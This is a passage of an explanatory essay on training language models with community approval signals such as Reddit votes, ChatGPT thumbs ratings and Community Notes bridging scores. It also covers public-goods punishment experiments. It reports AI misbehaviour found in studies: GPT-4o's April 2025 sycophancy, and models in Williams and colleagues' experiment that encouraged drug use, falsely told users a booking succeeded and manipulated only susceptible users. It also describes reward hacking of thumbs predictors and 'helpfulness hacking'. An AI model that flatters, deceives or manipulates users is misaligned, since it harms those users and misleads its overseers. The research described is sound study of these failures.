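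Three language models judged replies from differently trained versions of the same small model. The density-trained version won 72 to 81 per cent of comparisons with an ordinary instruction-trained version, and 60 to 66 per cent with one given examples of the community's writing in its prompt. It won only 54 to 58 per cent against a version trained to imitate the community's text. For the Reddit eating-disorder community, the paper's table gives 53.8 per cent, which is barely distinguishable from a tie, but its text gives 58.8.

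The judges rated replies for relevance and authenticity. Authenticity meant consistency with the community's usual tone, framing and style, so both the reward and the test favoured replies that resembled the community's own. Human experts checked a sample of 200 by the same two criteria, and the judges agreed with the experts' majority 78 per cent of the time. Nobody rated whether a reply could hurt the person who read it. If forum members often encouraged each other to skip meals, a reply that did the same could win on both criteria.

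An example from the paper's appendix shows that the score can have little to do with safety. Someone had written that pharmacies were mixing their own semaglutide, a weight-loss drug, during a shortage, and that this was not necessarily unsafe. A member answered that nobody could guarantee the safety of such products. Given two candidate replies, the program ranked an unrelated description of the keto diet above a muddled question from a supposed pharmacist. Neither candidate was close to anything the community had accepted, so the ranking was mostly noise, but training would still have used it as a preference.

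Gerard and Volkova warn that the method reproduces whatever a community accepts, including misinformation and harmful norms, and that any correction has to come from outside the signal. People who only read, or who have left, don't contribute to the record, though the resulting model may affect them. A coordinated group could also shift what looks normal by posting and voting together. Gerard and Volkova say developers still need explicit human supervision where a community is small, polarised, changing fast or harmful. Where consent, governance and ways to seek redress are missing, they would use the method to study communities, not to deploy models in them.

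### What Reddit votes reward

Votes at least record a reaction to a particular contribution. In *The Language of Approval*, Goyal, Lambert and Chandrasekharan (2026) examined which features of a post's language attract votes, using 11 million posts from 100 Reddit communities between May and September 2020. They compared posts that scored in the top quarter for their community and month with bottom-half posts from the same community and day, adjusting for each poster's earlier scores, activity and account age.

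Their results are odds ratios, which are easier to understand when converted to probabilities. For a post with a 25 per cent chance of a high score, the table shows how that chance changes when one feature increases by one standard deviation and everything else stays the same.

| Feature of the post | Odds ratio | New chance of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Invites a broad discussion instead of asking for specific help | 1.43 | 32% |
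| Easy to read | 1.40 | 32% |
| Hedged wording ("maybe", "perhaps") | 0.97 | 24% |
| Toxic language | 0.95 | 24% |
| Many linking words ("and", "whereas") | 0.92 | 23% |
| Large share of questions | 0.71 | 19% |

Toxicity, which a program scored from the text, is the item in this list closest to harm, and it reduced approval far less than asking questions did. A model trained on these votes would learn to avoid questions much more strongly than insults, even though someone who asks for help does no damage and may need an answer. Moderators may remove the most hostile posts before many people vote on them, which would make the effect of toxicity look smaller than it is. A toxicity score also misses most of the harm that a forum's advice can do, because harmful advice can be polite, like the reply that recommends spraying open flowers.

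Goyal and colleagues call their estimates causal, but this assumes they adjusted for everything that affects both a post's wording and its score. They couldn't adjust for pictures, for instance. The label for the first feature is also their interpretation, based on reading the posts at either extreme and checking that reading with a language model.

Goyal and colleagues then compared the features that earned votes with the written rules of five communities. The rules mostly covered what members may not post, how to format a post and how to stay civil. They hardly covered most of the features that earned votes, such as precise comparisons, numbers and plans for the future. The researchers call this a policy-practice gap. Five communities out of 100 is a small sample, and they chose the ones where their models predicted votes best. But the audit does suggest that a model can learn different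 things from written rules than from votes, such as civility from the rules and starting a discussion in plain language from the votes.

They caution that community rewards differ from social values. Members may reward entertainment over information and agreement over challenges to the consensus. A raw vote total can't correct for this because it counts every supporter equally. Some systems instead weight raters by viewpoint.

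### Whether a model can tell what a community values

If language models already understood each community's values, an engineer could ask one to judge replies instead of using votes. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 75,000 comments from 15 Reddit communities. The models had to distinguish comments in the top 5 per cent of their community's scores from comments below the 70th percentile. They were scored on the probability of ranking a random high-scoring comment above a random low-scoring one, so guessing gives 0.50.

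GPT-4o scored 0.62, the best result among models that received only instructions, even though its prompt included a description of the community and the preceding comment. A much smaller model trained on each community's own votes scored 0.74. With basic instructions, the large models rejected more than 80 per cent of the comments that communities had valued. They marked down short jokes and casual swearing, and in gaming forums they rejected references that only regulars would understand. In expert communities they sometimes made the opposite mistake and approved comments that sounded authoritative but were wrong. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

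Non-toxicity was a worse guide than chance, with a score of 0.45, which means the high-scoring comments tended to be slightly more toxic than the low-scoring ones. The study of 100 communities found a small penalty for toxicity, but it covered posts from 2020 rather than comments from 2016 and 2017, and it adjusted for other features of the text. Neither result suggests that votes are a sensitive measure of hostility.

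Some features also predicted higher approval in some communities and lower approval in others. Polite and supportive language was the strongest sign of a valued comment in advice communities, but it counted slightly against a comment in gaming, science and politics. Questions helped in science communities and hurt in advice ones. A reward model trained on advice forums and then used to score replies on a gaming forum would therefore get some of these features backwards.

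Even the best model was far from perfect, probably in part because votes depend on things that aren't in the text, such as how early a comment appeared and how many people saw it. *VASTU* also mentions bandwagon effects, in which people vote for comments that already have votes. An engineer who trains a model on raw vote totals therefore rewards it partly for luck.

### How thumbs entered the training of GPT-4o

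User approval can also distort a chatbot's training. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, telling users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the April update made ChatGPT more sycophantic. During reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores each reply on several reward signals, such as correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like it, and the weights on these signals shape the finished model. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT, and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial when tested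 separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

An invented example shows how harmless-looking changes can add up to this. Suppose the main signal gives an honest reply 8 points and a flattering one 5, while the thumbs signal gives the honest reply 4 and the flattering one 9. If w is the weight on thumbs and the main signal has the rest, then

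honest reply = 8 − 4w
flattering reply = 5 + 4w

With a weight of 0.2 on thumbs, the honest reply still wins by 7.2 to 5.8. If the developers then add another signal with the same bias and weight, the combined weight w is in effect 0.4, and the flattering reply wins by 6.6 to 6.4. Either addition would have left the honest reply ahead if tested alone.

OpenAI's checks missed the problem partly because they relied on users' approval, as the training had. Before the release, the company gave the model to a small number of users, and they liked it on measures that included their thumbs and their preferences between replies. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no test for sycophancy that could block a release, and it gave more weight to the users. A model that has learned to please people will do well in a test of whether it pleases them, just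 as the density-trained model did well when judges looked for a community's usual style.

OpenAI says it has since been adding tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to giving hands-on testing more weight and to treating behaviour problems, such as deception, as grounds for stopping a release even when the user data look good. Its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the failure to a focus on short-term feedback and promises to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

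This is a company's early account of its own mistake, and it doesn't isolate the effect of the thumbs ratings. OpenAI writes only that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. It also says the signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The proposed switch to long-term satisfaction would help a user who later regrets an impulsive decision the model encouraged, but not anyone else the decision hurt.

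### Training on simulated users

Five months before the release, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) described a more extreme version of this problem in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained small language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models. The main model had already been through safety training and at the start behaved well in almost every setting.

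Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned to do whatever earned a thumbs-up. When simulated users wanted encouragement to take drugs or steal, it encouraged them. In another setting, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking system returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to say that the booking had succeeded.

In the first of these settings, Williams and colleagues then made only 2 per cent of the users susceptible. These users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded sound advice. The model learned to recognise the susceptible users from descriptions of their character and encouraged harmful behaviour only in them.

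To see why training favours this, suppose each user gives +1 to the reply they like and −1 to the other kind. A model that gives everyone sound advice earns an average of

0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−1) = 0.96

A model that tells the two groups apart earns 1.00. The gain is small, but nothing in the reward discourages making the distinction. With a single score for everyone, as on the gardening forum, the majority outvotes the minority. A model that adapts to each user can satisfy both groups, even when doing so harms the minority.

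The safeguards worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, but those tests often failed to flag the trained models. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better, though in the booking task it led the model to stop lying about the booking and start talking users out of travelling, which the filter was less likely to catch.

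Williams and colleagues simulated their users, and they acknowledge that some of the feedback was unrealistic. Their models were also small by current standards. The experiment therefore shows what training can do when some people reward harmful replies, but it doesn't measure how many people do so. It also suggests an advantage of paid annotators, since a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it and can't tailor its behaviour to that person's weaknesses.

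Later evidence from real products suggests more ordinary problems with thumbs. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes the repeated improvement of chatbots that were already in public use. Its developers trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up. The predictions correlated well with the developers' main reward model, but they proved unsuitable as a direct target for reinforcement learning, for several reasons:

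- Users often skipped the button when the chatbot asked a useful question and pressed it when they got their final answer, so the predictor favoured long answers over clarifying questions.
- Users tended to press it at the end of a conversation, where phrases such as "have a good night" are common, so those phrases looked valuable.
- Some kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play, had a different ratio of positive to negative ratings from others, so the predictor could score a reply by recognising the kind of conversation it came from.
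- The predictor relied too much on how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little on the latest reply.

Users' thumbs-up did reflect satisfaction, but users gave them at particular moments, so the predictor learned to recognize those moments as well as the quality of the replies. This can happen without a gullible user or a manipulative model. The developers kept the predictions only as an extra score for ranking candidate replies.

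A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes how a reward model comes to score agreement with the user more highly when people prefer replies that mirror their views. It also reports that larger models are more sycophantic because they are better at working out what a user believes. If so, making models more capable won't by itself solve sycophancy.

### People who learn outrage from likes

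People also respond to approval, although far less completely than a model in training. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021), in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*, studied 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. They trained a program to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as anger, disgust or contempt at a perceived moral violation, together with blame or a wish to punish. They then tested whether users expressed more outrage after their earlier outrage got more likes and shares.

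If the likes and shares for a Twitter user's outrage doubled on one day, the user expressed only about 2 to 3 per cent more outrage on the next day they tweeted. This estimate adjusts for how much the person tweeted and for approval of their other tweets. The effect was smaller for people with a longer history on Twitter, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked.

Twitter data can't establish that the likes caused the change, so Brady and colleagues also ran two experiments with 240 people in a simulated version of Twitter. In each of 30 rounds, participants chose an outraged or a neutral tweet to post, then saw how many likes it received. In the first experiment, outrage earned more likes on average, and participants chose it more often as the rounds went on. Because the experimenters had given them an incentive to collect likes, this shows that people can learn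 what a network rewards, but not how much they care about those rewards elsewhere.

Participants also learned by watching. Before the first round, some scrolled through 12 tweets, three quarters of them outraged, while others saw only neutral ones. Those who saw the outrage chose an outraged tweet in the first round by odds of almost five to one, before receiving any likes. Likes then changed their behaviour less than the other group's. In the Twitter data, approval likewise had a weaker effect on users in more politically extreme networks, where outrage was more common. The language models in NormGym's café, by contrast, learned very little from watching others comply.

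Expressing outrage is a peer sanction, because it blames someone and often calls for punishment. Likes for outrage therefore reward people for sanctioning others, and can make sanctions more frequent even when the harm people object to has not increased.

The effect may spread through what people believe about each other. Brady, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks*, found that people overestimate the outrage in others' messages and, as a result, the hostility of a group's norms. If forum members behave like the conformist punishers, overestimating the group's anger could make the group angrier, though neither study tested the full sequence.

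An engineer who exported a year of angry replies would then be collecting sanctions that likes had already influenced. If mocking a member for using Latin names earned more likes than objecting to an insecticide, the replies would come to include more mockery and fewer objections, and a model trained on them would learn what members enjoyed condemning.

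## Groups that vote on who may be punished

An engineer who doesn't want a model to learn whatever members enjoy condemning could let only some of their reactions count toward its reward. Economists have tried a similar restriction in the public goods game by letting groups vote in advance on whom their members may fine. In *Who to punish?*, Ertan, Page and Putterman (2009) report that none of their groups ever voted to allow punishing high contributors.

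According to the working paper behind the article, *Can Endogenously Chosen Institutions Mitigate the Free-Rider Problem and Reduce Perverse Punishment?* (2005), the participants were 160 Brown University students in 40 groups of four that stayed together for 30 rounds. Each student received 10 experimental dollars a round, and each dollar put in the pot paid every member 40 cents. Removing a dollar from someone else's earnings cost 25 cents.

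Members voted separately on whether they could reduce the earnings of someone who had given less than the group's average that round, exactly the average, or more than the average. Each proposal needed more votes for than against, so a tie kept the ban. Half the groups played three rounds without fines and three with unrestricted fines before voting, and then voted three times, eight rounds apart. The other groups voted before playing and then every six rounds, five times in total. Before each later vote, students saw which rules the groups in their session had chosen and how much those groups had contributed and earned.

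| Whom the group allowed its members to punish | Group votes (out of 160) |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 56 |
| Only below-average contributors | 98 |
| Below-average and average contributors | 4 |
| Only average contributors | 2 |
| Above-average contributors, under any rule | 0 |

Of the 20 groups that had tried unrestricted fines, 10 banned all punishment in their first vote, but 17 eventually let members fine low contributors. By the final vote, nearly all the groups in both versions of the experiment had done so.

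Some students did want to punish generosity. Seventeen per cent of individual votes were in favour of allowing it, and 28 per cent of punishments in the rounds with unrestricted fines had hit above-average contributors. One student who had severely punished a groupmate for contributing everything explained that when someone does something morally superior, you feel uncomfortable and want to get back at them.

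### What the voted rule changed

Seventeen groups voted to allow fines for low contributors only. In the first three rounds after that change, 14 of them contributed more than they had with unrestricted fines, and two contributed less. Unrestricted fines had also raised contributions, but not earnings, because they destroyed money. Under the voted rule, groups contributed more and earned more.

Ertan and colleagues also compared pairs of groupmates who had contributed different amounts. Without punishment, the one who gave less always ends up richer. This happened in 72 per cent of pairs with unrestricted fines and in 35 per cent under the voted rule.

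Practice may explain some of the improvement, because unrestricted fines always came first and lasted only three rounds. Groups also chose when to change their rules. So the experiment is better evidence of what these students would vote for than of how much the rule contributed to the improvement.

By these estimates, the reward-maximising agent would learn to match the others' average contribution, much like an agent that its groupmates sanction for being different. Keeping a dollar saves it 60 cents. If it gives less than the average, keeping one more dollar adds about 89 cents in fines when punishment is unrestricted, and between 97 cents and $1.22 under the voted rule, so it earns more by giving more. If it gives more than the average, each extra dollar it gives adds 38 cents in fines when punishment is unrestricted. The voted rule removes those fines, but the agent still saves 60 cents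 by giving a dollar less.

The rule therefore protects generous members but can't correct a custom of giving little. If all four members give 2 dollars, nobody is below average and nobody can be fined. Contributions in these groups nevertheless tended to rise until shortly before the end, perhaps because some students wanted to give a lot and the rest had to keep up to avoid fines.

### Why a ballot can stop a grudge

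When members punish individually, a single hostile member can fine a generous one, but a rule allowing such fines needs a majority vote. The table shows how much this matters if members form their opinions independently and everyone votes. The first row uses the share of votes at Brown for allowing the punishment of high contributors. The other two use the range Bruhin and colleagues found for the share of students in the Arabic-speaking and formerly communist countries who punished both free riders and contributors.

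| Share of people who favour punishing high contributors | Chance that a group of four has at least one | Chance that a group of four votes for it | Chance that a group of 101 votes for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 53% | 2% | almost 0% |
| 44% | 90% | 23% | 11% |
| 59% | 97% | 46% | 97% |

A vote can all but eliminate a minority's hostility, but in a large group it turns a modest majority's hostility into a near-certain rule.

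The timing of the vote may also help. Students vote on which kind of behaviour can be punished in future rounds, so they can't target the person who has just annoyed them, and they may themselves be punished if they vote to allow punishment of above-average contributors and later become one. In half the groups, students first voted before anyone had contributed, when nobody had anything to avenge. But calm can't be the whole explanation, because the later votes followed many rounds of play and still never allowed the punishment of high contributors.

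Self-interest probably matters more, because even a free rider loses money when a generous groupmate stops giving. Ertan and colleagues suggest that selfish and cooperative students together outvoted the few who wanted to punish generosity. Students who gave more than their groupmates were more likely to support fines for low contributors.

At Brown, the group chose the rule and individuals then decided whether to impose each fine. Voting on every fine can be slower and less certain. *Implementing punishment and reward in the public goods game* found that contributions were lower when a majority had to agree on sanctions than when individuals decided, and lower still when the decision had to be unanimous. Members often failed to agree on any sanction. Other experiments have had better results with majority votes on individual fines.

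### When targets can punish back

A rule that protects high contributors also protects the people most likely to punish free riders. Players had no such protection in Nikiforakis (2008), *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*. After each punishment stage, they learned who had punished them and could pay to punish those people in return. Cooperators became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without punishment.

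The earlier working paper, *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (2004), reports on groups that the experimenter reshuffled every round. Players retaliated against a quarter of the 136 punishments. In the final round they contributed an average of 3.1 tokens out of 20, compared with 1.8 when nobody could punish and 9.3 in a separate session where players could punish but not retaliate. These averages come from only a few sessions of 12 people, but they suggest that occasional retaliation is enough to discourage enforcement.

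*Collective Sanction Enforcement* (Kamei, Sharma and Walker, 2025) reviews later work and concludes that cooperation suffers when only the target of a punishment can retaliate, but improves when every member of the group can punish anyone for how they punished. The group can then discipline a person who fines a cooperator.

### Whether it works elsewhere

The students who voted all attended an American university, and Boston had the least antisocial punishment of the 16 cities. A ban on punishing generous members should pass easily there. It could fail in a place like Muscat if people vote the way they punish. They may not, since someone who fines a groupmate in anger might still vote against a general rule that allows it.

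Kamei and colleagues list 11 studies in which groups that played repeatedly benefited from voting on a punishment rule. They add that voting may work less well when members differ from one another or meet only once. In their own experiment, which compared Britain with India, anonymous onlookers could fine the players of a single game and then fine one another. In Britain, onlookers punished those who had let a cheat go or fined a cooperator. In India, only letting a cheat go drew noticeably more punishment. After all expected fines, cheating a cooperative partner was still profitable in India but not in Britain.

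More evidence comes from experiments in which people choose which group to join rather than choose its rules. In 2006, Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach let 84 people choose before every round between a group whose members could punish and reward one another and one whose members could not. At first 37 per cent chose the group with sanctions, but by the thirtieth round 93 per cent did.

*The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The table compares final-round results from the original experiment and four of the new sites. Earnings include the 20 extra tokens everyone received.

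| Site | Chose sanctions | Contribution with sanctions | Contribution without | Earnings with sanctions | Earnings without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2006 | 93% | 19.3 | 3.2 | 51.4 | 41.9 |
| Zurich | 97% | 19.8 | 2.0 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
| Valencia | 92% | 10.7 | 1.3 | 45.3 | 40.8 |
| Warsaw | 83% | 18.0 | 2.4 | 45.8 | 41.4 |
| Oxford | 64% | 14.4 | 2.2 | 42.6 | 41.3 |

The replication met all its criteria in five cities. In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings wasn't statistically significant. At every site, people in the group with sanctions earned less at first, so a community that judged the arrangement after a few rounds would probably have abandoned it.

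The pandemic forced Lo Iacono and colleagues to drop planned sessions in New York, Santiago and Abu Dhabi. But *Culture and prevalence of sanctioning institutions*, by Gürdal and Gürerk, reports a similar comparison in Germany and Turkey, and the group with sanctions clearly prevailed in both countries. This is encouraging, given how much antisocial punishment Herrmann and colleagues found in Istanbul. But people who join a group with sanctions haven't agreed on who deserves them, and they can still fine generous members.

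Choosing sanctions doesn't guarantee cooperation among language models either. In Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' version of this game, copies of o3-mini at its medium reasoning setting always chose the group with sanctions, yet contributed an average of only 11 out of 20 tokens.

### What a majority may choose

The students at Brown had a financial reason to protect unusual generosity, because each extra dollar a groupmate contributed earned them 40 cents. The gardeners have no such reason to protect Latin names. Those who find the names pretentious would lose nothing by voting to allow sanctions against members who use them. The experiment therefore suggests that voters will protect unusual behaviour that benefits them, but it is not evidence that they will tolerate harmless differences.

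A majority can also approve a rule that harms the group. Suppose a rule gives three members 2 dollars each and costs the fourth 10 dollars. It passes by three votes to one, and the group loses 4 dollars overall. Ertan and colleagues mention a political example, in which legislators approve local projects that cost the country more than they are worth. Groups that punish people for refusing to make wasteful contributions might likewise vote to keep punishing them.

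On the forum, 600 gardeners could decide that pesticide advice is a matter of taste and that complaints about it shouldn't count. They would outvote the 60 beekeepers, and neighbours who keep bees but don't use the forum couldn't vote at all. A vote shows that most members accept a rule, but not whom it harms. Protecting people outside the majority may also require limits that members can't vote away.

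### Using a rule to filter rewards

The gardeners could apply the same idea to training by agreeing, before the engineer collects any votes, that a downvote counts only if the reply is dangerous, false or abusive. Someone would then check each downvoted reply against the rule. The engineer would keep the downvotes for bleach and vinegar and discard any that didn't qualify, such as those for Latin names.

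Discarding downvotes isn't enough if upvotes still count. In the earlier example, replies with Latin names averaged −2 votes and the rest averaged +3. Suppose the −2 consists of one upvote and three downvotes, and the other replies get three upvotes and no downvotes. Without the disallowed downvotes, a reply with Latin names scores +1. Since such replies make up 40 per cent of the total, the overall average is

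0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 3 = 2.2

Replies with Latin names still score 1.2 below average, so training would continue to make them rarer. The engineer could avoid this by using only the permitted downvotes, in which case both kinds of reply would score zero.

A filter also can't add sanctions that nobody imposed. The insecticide reply received no downvotes, so it keeps a score of zero even if the rule describes it as dangerous. The engineer would need a separate signal for harms that members overlook.

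The rule is harder to apply on a forum than in the experiment. At Brown, a computer calculated the average and blocked forbidden fines. A forum needs people or a model to decide what counts as dangerous or false, and their mistakes would enter the reward. Members could also get around the rule by giving an acceptable reason for a downvote, such as calling a reply misleading when they really object to its Latin names.

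*Altared Environments*, an anonymous draft, tests part of this idea in a simulation where 16 agents plant and eat berries and can fire at one another. In one version, an "altar" in the middle of the map displays the approved colour, red. An agent gains 10 points for hitting someone who hasn't planted red and loses 10 for hitting someone who has. Another version keeps the same rewards but hides the rule.

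Groups with the altar earned the most, followed by groups with the hidden rule and then groups whose agents could fire freely. Agents with the altar also kept punishing violations, whereas those with the hidden rule largely stopped. But the researchers chose the rule, and it filters only the rewards for punishing. A target loses 10 points whether or not it broke the rule, so unjustified sanctions still affect its reward. A filter for the forum model would have to cancel that loss.

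A language-model agent may also have to work out which of several rule-giving institutions its group follows. *Normative Modules* (2024) gave agents an added component for doing this. Agents with the component identified the institution faster than those without it and adjusted their behaviour accordingly. The study did not test whether the institution's rules were good.

### Rules from the public

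In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on them, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. The project shows that a developer can train a model on rules chosen by the public. It didn't test whether such rules can filter users' reactions, because the principles guided judgements of the model's replies and didn't determine which reactions could count as a reward.

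Written rules also have weaknesses. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Tan and colleagues, 2025) argues that plain text leaves too much open about what a value is and how to apply it. For example, a moderation system might enforce a ban on slurs even when members of a minority use one to describe themselves. The paper also criticises training on preferences, because it can't distinguish what people value from the effects of impulse, addiction or social pressure. It proposes representing values together with the reasons for them, but describes this approach as still mostly theoretical.

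Gillian Hadfield and her co-workers propose that new public bodies, which they call model specification institutions, interpret rules. Citizens' assemblies, expert panels or juries would write and update standards for AI agents. Each institution would also publish examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct, supply reward models for training, and answer questions from agents as they work. Democratic procedures, not AI companies, would determine who takes part.

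One example is an agent that chooses suppliers for a shop. A local politician asks the shop to drop a supplier who opposed his re-election. A retailers' association could already have set up an institution whose rules require agents to ignore such political pressure. If the politician instead accused the supplier of unfair labour practices, the agent could ask the institution whether a court had confirmed the accusation, or refer the case to a jury. A fixed list of rules couldn't settle every such case in advance.

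The proposal also separates avoiding punishment from obeying rules. Hadfield and her co-workers would measure obedience by counting all of an agent's violations, whether or not anyone was likely to punish them. This would expose an agent that behaves well only where it might be caught, provided the evaluators can see the violations. The proposal is still a research plan, and Hadfield's group hasn't tested whether such institutions would produce better rules or better-behaved agents.

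*Institutional AI* (2026) proposes generating the training data inside institutions. Groups of agents would interact under rules that make compliance each agent's best choice, and developers would train models on the resulting behaviour. This would work only if the institutions improved behaviour, and adding punishment alone didn't do so for the small models that Teo studied. If an institution enforced a wasteful rule, a model trained on its agents' behaviour would learn to comply with that rule too.

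Better rules also don't guarantee that a model will treat them as binding. Baum and colleagues point out that an agent can be aware of a rule without being governed by it, and that training may score even the agent's stated reasoning about the rule.

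## Community Notes: counting agreement between people who usually disagree

A community can accept every reaction and change how it adds them up, instead of agreeing in advance which ones count. Community Notes works this way on X (formerly Twitter). Volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. Researchers call this a bridging algorithm. X began testing the system in 2021, and Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since introduced or tried similar ones.

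A poor rating is a peer sanction because it can keep a volunteer's note from being shown. Raters aren't impartial, however. *The Benefit of Collective Intelligence in Community-Based Content Moderation* (2026) cites evidence that they flag posts from the other political side more often and rate notes from their own side as more helpful. X designed the algorithm to discount this partisanship.

### How a note gets its score

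Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, explain the central formula. Several of them work on Community Notes. The algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating as

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

- μ is the overall average.
- i_u is the rater's leniency, or how much more generous this person is than others.
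- i_n is the note's general helpfulness.
- f_u × f_n is the effect of shared viewpoint. It raises the prediction when the rater and the note lean the same way and lowers it when they lean in opposite directions.

The algorithm estimates raters' positions from their past ratings, without being given their beliefs. The resulting scale usually corresponds to left and right in politics.

The algorithm chooses values that keep the prediction errors small, but it also penalises large values. *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026) reports that the penalty on general helpfulness is five times the penalty on viewpoint (0.15 against 0.03). When either could explain a rating, the algorithm therefore tends to attribute it to viewpoint. X publishes a note only if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes several other checks.

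Suppose 100 people rate two notes, one partisan and one mild. Eighty of them are in a camp at +0.5 on the viewpoint scale, and 20 are in a camp at −0.5. For each person, the overall average plus leniency comes to 0.2. Everyone in the larger camp rates the partisan note helpful, and everyone in the smaller camp rates it unhelpful. For the mild note, 40 per cent of each camp choose "helpful" and the rest choose "somewhat helpful", which gives an average rating of 0.7.

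If we ignore the penalties, the partisan note has to satisfy two equations:

1 = 0.2 + i_n + 0.5 × f_n
0 = 0.2 + i_n − 0.5 × f_n

The solution is i_n = 0.3 and f_n = 1.

| Note | Average in larger camp | Average in smaller camp | Plain average | General helpfulness (i_n) | Viewpoint (f_n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partisan | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.0 |
| Mild | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.0 |

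The partisan note has the higher plain average, but only the mild one qualifies for publication. Including the penalties lowers their helpfulness scores to about 0.29 and 0.44 but doesn't change the outcome.

If the camps swapped opinions, the partisan note's plain average would fall from 0.80 to 0.20, but its helpfulness score would still be 0.30. A camp therefore gains nothing by being larger. But either camp can usually block a note by firmly rejecting it, which keeps the note's score below 0.40.

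### Most notes never appear

The penalty also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte shows that it works roughly like adding nine imaginary ratings that give the note no credit. If a note has k ratings, and r is their average after subtracting the overall average, leniency and viewpoint, then

i_n ≈ r × k / (k + 9)

For the mild note, r is 0.5. With 20 ratings, half from each camp, it would score only 0.34. Its score would rise to 0.40 once it had 36 ratings, even if nobody's opinion changed.

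X published about 11 per cent of the notes that volunteers and AI systems wrote between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256). Selvam and colleagues report that 7.9 per cent of the notes written up to January 2025 had the status "helpful", 4.0 per cent "not helpful" and 88.1 per cent "needs more ratings". *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites an average delay of 26 hours for published notes, by which time most people who will see a post have seen it. It also cites a study in which 74 per cent of misleading posts with accurate notes never displayed them.

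Community Notes is particularly weak on disputed subjects because it waits for agreement, which will be slowest to come where people disagree most. *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2026) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of 1.9 million notes.

The notes that do appear seem to be fairly accurate, at least on medical subjects. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite a study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines that judged 97 per cent of them entirely accurate. That figure may not hold for other subjects, because raters can check claims about vaccines against authoritative sources. The paper also cites a study in which reposts fell by 46 per cent after a note appeared.

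### Training a model to write for both camps

*Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (Li, De et al., 2025) proposes training language models on this score. Developers would first train a reward model to predict how different kinds of people would rate a draft note, then combine the predictions into the draft's expected general helpfulness and use it as the reward. A draft that one camp is predicted to love and the other to reject would receive a lower reward than one that both are predicted to like mildly. The gardening engineer's reward model, by contrast, gives each reply a single score that mostly reflects the majority's taste.

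Li, De and colleagues call the method reinforcement learning from community feedback. They warn that a model trained this way might learn to write persuasive, well-sourced notes that are false, which they call "helpfulness hacking", or might settle on a bland style that nobody objects to.

Rewarding agreement between opposing camps could favour bland replies. Suppose the gardening forum is divided between people who keep neat lawns and people who let them grow wild. Someone asks how to help insects, and the model drafts two replies. "Stop mowing until June" should get an average rating of 1.0 from the wild camp and 0.2 from the neat one, for a helpfulness score of 0.4. "Every garden is different" should get 0.7 from both, for a score of 0.5. Training would favour the second reply, although it doesn't answer the question. To counter this, Li, De and colleagues suggest also rewarding notes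 that try a new style or approach, but they didn't test the idea.

X has since built a system, the Community Writer, that uses part of the proposal. It drafts notes with two models, one of which was trained further on Community Notes data to write notes people find helpful. Another model, trained on the same kind of data, predicts whether a draft will earn "helpful" status, and the system discards drafts that seem likely to fail. Miller and colleagues describe the system's training only in general terms, so it isn't clear whether predicted agreement between camps served as the reward.

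In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41 per cent of all proposed notes and 52 per cent of published ones, while using only 22 per cent of the ratings. These results are impressive, but they don't isolate the effect of training, because the system also chooses which posts to write about, is usually the first to submit a note, and deletes notes that get poor early ratings, sometimes after only three ratings. Deleting notes early saves raters' time, but it could remove an accurate note because the first few people to see it were on the side that disliked it.

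A model can also win broad approval without training on ratings. In *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, Li and Bakker (2026) gave ordinary language models instructions and search tools and had them write 1,614 notes on X over three months. Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all rated these notes higher on average than human-written ones. X still published a smaller share of them (13 per cent, against 18 per cent of human-written notes), probably because they appeared later and received fewer ratings (a median of 22, against 51).

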